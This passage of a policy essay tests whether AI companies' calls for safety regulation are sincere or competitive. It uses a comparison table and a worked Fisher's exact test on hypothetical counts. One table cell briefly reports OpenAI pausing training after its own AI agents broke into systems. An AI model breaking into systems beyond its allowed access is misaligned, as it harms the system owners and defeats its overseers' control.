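A company is more believable when it asks for a measure that would be expensive for itself. When Trump dismissed the September calls for a slowdown, he asked whether an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". They seldom do, but they often ask for rules that they can afford and their competitors can't. However, costs are hard to estimate from outside, and a company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs enough, as Salop and Scheffman showed.

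One way to check whether a safety claim is strategic is to compare it with what the speaker said when its position in the race was different. If the position changed and the message didn't, the position probably didn't produce the message. Altman asked for licensing in May 2023, when GPT-4 led. Two years later, in a much closer race, he told the Senate that a European-style system of prior approval would be "disastrous", and in November 2026 he proposed limits on AI's intelligence. His views may have followed politics more than rank, since a president hostile to regulation took office between the first two statements. The test is unfair to anyone whose fears grew because the models improved. It also fails to catch a company that has said the same thing for ten years because saying it was always to its advantage.

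A safety claim is more credible if the speaker has already made a sacrifice for safety, because an insincere company would find that hard to copy. Speaking publicly can itself hurt a company. Anthropic told investors that its public positions on safety might lead to investigations, lost government contracts and trouble with employees' visas, according to the Greek site Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. But outsiders often can't measure a sacrifice, and a trailing developer may have little to give up. People also make real sacrifices for beliefs that they then defend dishonestly. Edison, for example, kept his company's alternating-current system off the market while his associates misled officials about the danger.

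If a proposal exempts the speaker, that suggests the aim is to burden someone else. Anthropic's June framework would cover developers of very large models whose annual revenue from AI exceeds $500 million or whose annual budget for AI research exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthropic earned about $35 billion in the year to September, so the framework would cover it. But a rule that formally covers everyone can still burden smaller developers more, because many compliance costs are fixed. Some exemptions are also sensible, because a small company's weak models may pose little danger.

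A company has less room to exaggerate a safety claim if it expects outsiders to check it. Amodei offered embedded evaluators for this purpose. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but thinks all his proposals benefit Anthropic, and he doubts that the evaluators would stay independent. If the company's backers pay them as much as its engineers earn, they depend on the company. If they earn only a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for a job there. Bank supervisors, the precedent Amodei cites, have the force of government behind them. Outsiders also cannot verify a forecast of catastrophe until it is too late.

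One test is whether the claim is repeated where false statements carry legal penalties, such as under oath or in a prospectus, because executives choose their words more carefully there. The test works better for reassurances, and for statements about what the company has done, than for warnings. As Anthropic's filing shows, false reassurances may carry much heavier legal penalties than false warnings.

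The table applies the tests to five proposals. It includes Brown's campaign because his private letters show that competition was part of its purpose.

| Test | Brown's 300-volt limit, 1888 | Musk signs the pause letter, 2023 | Musk proposes that rivals review each other's models, July 2026 | Anthropic's call for a federal law, November 2026 | OpenAI's call for limits, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
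| Who bears the cost? | Westinghouse and others selling alternating current | OpenAI first | All developers, though leaders have more secrets to lose | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Same view in another position? | Unclear | He had warned of the danger since 2014, before he had an AI company | Partly: the 2023 letter asked for outside audits | No: Amodei saw little sense in a pause in 2023 | Partly: Altman wanted licensing in 2023 but not prior approval in 2025 |
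| Cost accepted first? | Edison kept a rival system off the market | None | None known | A six-week delay and the transfer of senior staff | Pauses in training, after its own agents' break-ins |
| Speaker exempt? | Yes | In practice, for its first models | No | No | No |
| Can outsiders verify? | The voltage, but not Brown's death toll | The size of training runs, in part | Only the reviewers could | Only with evaluators inside | Test scores, if companies agree on a common measure |
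| Repeated under legal penalty? | No | The warning, in court in 2026 | No | The warning, in its prospectus | The case for regulation, before the Senate in 2023 |

Brown's proposal looks worst on the cost and exemption tests, and Musk's signature in 2023 resembles it on both. The two proposals from November 2026 do better. Adding up the results would be a mistake, because the tests overlap and some matter more than others. Cost and exemption are probably the most useful, since a reader can judge them largely from the proposal, without guessing what the speaker believes.

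### Why calls for restraint follow a rival's advance

Even if most calls for a slowdown came from trailing developers soon after a rival released a better model, that would not be strong evidence of strategy, because honest alarm would produce the same pattern. A big jump in capability frightens people and also puts one company ahead of the others.

When one of five developers jumps ahead, the other four are behind. If all five were equally frightened and equally likely to call for restraint, 80% of the calls would still come from companies that were behind. To correct for this, we can compare rates and check whether each trailing developer is more likely to call for restraint than the front-runner.

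Even the rates can mislead, because the front-runner sees its own model months before anyone else. Its staff may have worried about the model earlier and in private, while its rivals learn about it on release day and react all at once. OpenAI's competitors did both when GPT-4 was released in March 2023, and the pause letter is dated eight days later.

Some events help show whether developers talk about safety because they are alarmed or because they are behind. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 frightened the whole industry without giving any developer a better model. OpenAI and Anthropic, both near the front, then spoke up most, which is hard to explain as an attempt to catch up, though OpenAI also had its own embarrassment to manage. The opposite case is a cheaper model that takes customers from a rival but is no more dangerous. If trailing developers talked more about safety after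 such a release, fear could hardly be the reason.

### Why a simple count isn't enough

There are also very few statements to compare. In a hypothetical example, developers that were behind made 12 public statements about the pace of AI and called for a slowdown in eight of them. Developers that were ahead made another 12 and called for a slowdown in four. A real collection might not be much larger than these 24 statements.

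A gap at least as large as the one between 67% and 33% would turn up more than one time in five even if position made no difference. Fisher's exact test gives this probability by counting the ways to choose which 12 of the 24 statements ask for slowing. There are 2,704,156 ways. In 297,926 of them, at least eight of the 12 belong to the trailing developers, and in another 297,926 at least eight belong to the leaders. Together these make up 22% of the total, so p is about 0.22.

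The result doesn't show that position is irrelevant either. In this example, trailing developers have four times the odds of asking for a slowdown, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.7 to 22, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a very large one. With twice as many statements in the same proportions, p would fall to 0.04.

Fisher's test also assumes that the statements are independent, and they usually aren't. Altman, Hassabis and Musk all endorsed Amodei's September essay within days. Counting these as four separate calls for restraint would exaggerate the evidence, because three were replies to the first.

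A researcher also has to choose how to measure whether a company is behind, and the result can differ between the Intelligence Index, the coding index, price and revenue. Testing five unrelated measures at the usual 5% level would give a 23% chance of at least one false positive. The chance would be lower here because the rankings are related, but someone who tried enough measures could probably find one on which a disliked company was behind when it made its statement.

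### A study that could do better

A better study would record whether each developer called for restraint in each month, including months when it said nothing. Researchers would decide in advance how to measure a developer's position in the race, and would use the scores available that month because later revisions change the ranking.

An assistant would first remove names and dates from each text so that the two people coding it would not know who wrote it or when. The coders would note what the speaker asked for, who would pay and whether the speaker was exempt, and would publish their level of agreement (kappa) for each question. A language model could handle a larger collection, but only with fixed instructions and regular checks against the human coders. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that commercial models' outputs on AI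 policy vary with the prompt and the model.

The analysis would then compare developers within the same month, when all of them had seen the same frightening news, and each developer with itself over time. In its simplest form:

call = developer's usual rate + month's effect + b × behind + error,

where "behind" is 1 for a trailing developer and 0 for the front-runner. The month's effect absorbs alarm that everyone shares, and the developer's usual rate absorbs the fact that some chief executives worry more than others. What remains, b, is how much more often a developer calls for restraint when it is behind.

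Even this study might be too small. Five developers over four years give 240 monthly records, 48 of them for front-runners. If front-runners called for restraint in 10% of months and trailing developers in 20%, a simple comparison would detect the difference less than half the time. The researchers could learn more from what developers ask for. If a trailing developer kept proposing thresholds just above the level of its own models, and raised them as its models improved, far fewer statements would be needed to show that its claims were strategic.

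A positive b would also leave the motive uncertain, because people who fall behind may sincerely come to see the race as more dangerous. To tell belief from tactics, researchers would need private documents from the same months, such as board papers and messages between executives. Courts have already released some such documents from OpenAI. Embedded evaluators could preserve others under an agreement to publish them after several years, when their commercial secrets had lost value.
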